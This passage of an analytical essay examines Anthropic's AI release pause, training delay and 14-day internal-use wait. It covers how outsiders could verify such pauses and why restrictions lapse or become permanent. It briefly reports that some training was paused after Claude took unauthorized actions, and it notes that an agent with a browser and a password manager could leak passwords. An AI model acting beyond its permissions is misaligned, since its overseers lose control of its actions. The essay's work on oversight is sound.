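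The pause is meant to end when the classifiers are better, but Anthropic has not said publicly how much better they must be. "Better" could mean missing half as many dangerous requests or a tenth as many. By early December, nobody had reported that the pause was over. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, wrote on 3 December that the training delay did not affect the models already on sale.

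Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic delayed one model's full internal deployment while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. The delay comes closer to a restriction for inadequate evidence, because the tests were still under way. It also addresses risks from staff use, which the pause in public releases does not.

**The training delay** moves the start of pre-training for Anthropic's next model from November to January. It restricts what the company builds rather than who may use a finished model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It also fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Training will start when Anthropic is satisfied with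 its progress, an exit condition even less specific than the one for releases.

**The 14-day wait** starts after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, staff may use the model for alignment and security work, but not for research that would make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) notes that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. He said Anthropic might lengthen its wait over time.

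Suppose a company takes 60 days to build each model and relies entirely on its latest model for the work. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 74 days and reduce the pace by 19%. A 90-day wait would lengthen it to 150 days and reduce the pace by 60%. The real effect would be smaller, because staff can keep using the previous model while they wait.

The 14-day wait gives testers some time, but it ends on schedule even if the company learns nothing. A release gate would require testers to find something out before the wait could end. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company could drop or extend any of them.

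### Can outsiders verify a pause?

When a company has not released a new model, outsiders can't tell whether it would have done so without a pause. Anthropic released the 5.1 versions of Fable and Mythos at the start of September and the 5.2 versions about ten weeks later. At that rate, the next versions would be due in mid-January, so outsiders couldn't distinguish a pause in December from the normal gap between launches.

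The 14-day wait is harder to check because it takes place entirely inside the company. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei doesn't say whether anyone checks the 14 days or records which jobs used the new model. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work. Work on making a model follow instructions could count as safety research, for example, although it would also make the model more useful.

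The criticism is fair, but outsiders' inability to confirm the pauses doesn't show that Anthropic invented them. A company could make its claims checkable without publishing its launch schedule. Before a pause, it could write down the model's name, the planned launch date and the exit condition, publish a hash of the document, and release the document when the pause ended. The document should include a long random number so that outsiders can't work out the date by computing the hash for every day of the year.

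A hash doesn't prove that the original launch date was realistic. A company could write down an ambitious date, miss it for ordinary reasons and call the delay a safety pause. An evaluator inside the company could check the date against engineering plans and messages from the time.

Evaluators could check the 14-day wait by sampling the log of computing jobs. Suppose 10,000 jobs used the new model during the two weeks, and 1% of them broke the rule. An evaluator who inspected 300 jobs at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. This works only if the log is complete and the evaluator can tell what each job was for, so the evaluator would also need to talk to the researchers.

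In September, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could not redact an embedded evaluator's finding just because it was unfavourable, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). METR's staff now have much of the access they would need to check a pause. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that AI companies have not given evaluators some of what "employee-like access" implies, partly to protect the companies' intellectual property.

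Companies sometimes disclose a pause only after much of it has passed. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after the incidents it disclosed in July, but didn't reveal the pause until the end of August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of the training had resumed by then. Some high-risk training environments stayed closed until staff had reviewed them by hand or updated the tools for monitoring them.

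Reopening the environments separately was sensible because one unsafe environment didn't have to delay the others. A developer could end a restricted release the same way, by restoring each function when the evidence for it is good enough. The developer should also test the restored functions together, since a web browser and a password manager may each be safe alone but let an agent leak passwords when it has both.

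### Permanent restrictions

A restriction can become permanent because nobody is responsible for ending it. The people who imposed it get no credit for lifting it and will be blamed if the system then causes harm. The people who would benefit may not know the system exists.

A restriction can also last indefinitely because no one can meet its condition, as might have happened with Fable's classifiers. Before imposing a restriction, the developer should check that a test could satisfy the condition and that it has the means to run that test. If the condition were fewer than one failure in a million uses, the coding agent's 12 customers would need almost 70 years to supply the evidence.

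Some people at Anthropic and OpenAI think permanent restrictions may be justified. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported these concerns in November, drawing on more than two dozen sources. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reported that staff were debating whether to restrict future models to internal use and whether to continue training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

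Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a compromise in which the companies would offer the models' abilities only through products for businesses, scientists and mathematicians. A company that intends this restriction to be permanent should say so and defend it. Calling it temporary would let the company avoid explaining why the public will never get the model.

### Restrictions that lapse

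A restriction may also end too early because the company wants the revenue. Anthropic completed the largest share offering on record in November. Its market value reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading and later settled around $1.3 trillion, Scripps News reports. Investors will expect new products, and each week of delay gives rivals more time to win customers.

Investors did not seem alarmed in the first weeks of Anthropic's pause. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, according to WPXI, but Tech Trenches points out that some index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. A pause of several quarters would test investors' patience more, because it would probably reduce reported revenue.

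Even light pressure to lift a restriction adds up over time. If there is a 3% chance each week that managers lift it without meeting its condition, the chance that they will have done so within six months is 55%. A company that wants a long restriction to hold therefore has to make it difficult to lift, for example by requiring approval from someone outside management.

Anthropic's policy does little to protect the November pause in this way. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objected that the February rewrite had no gate that a model must pass before deployment. Anthropic can still restrict a model, and has done so, but the decision depends mainly on its leaders' judgement. If a rival released a much better model in January, the same leaders could decide that the current classifiers were good enough after all.

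Writing the exit condition in advance helps prevent a restriction from ending too early or lasting too long. Managers who want to release the system early have to change the condition openly, and if they want to keep the restriction after the condition is met, they have to give a new reason. The developer should also decide beforehand what will happen if the evidence is still incomplete on the review date. If the restriction ends automatically, the team that wants the launch can just wait, but if it continues automatically, everyone may forget about it. The restriction should therefore continue, but the approver should have to publish the reason, the next test and a new review date.

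After two such extensions, the developer should have to adopt a different safeguard, permanently narrow the product, or abandon the release. For the November pause, Anthropic could publish the share of dangerous requests its classifiers now miss, the share it would accept, and the name of an outside laboratory that will repeat the test.
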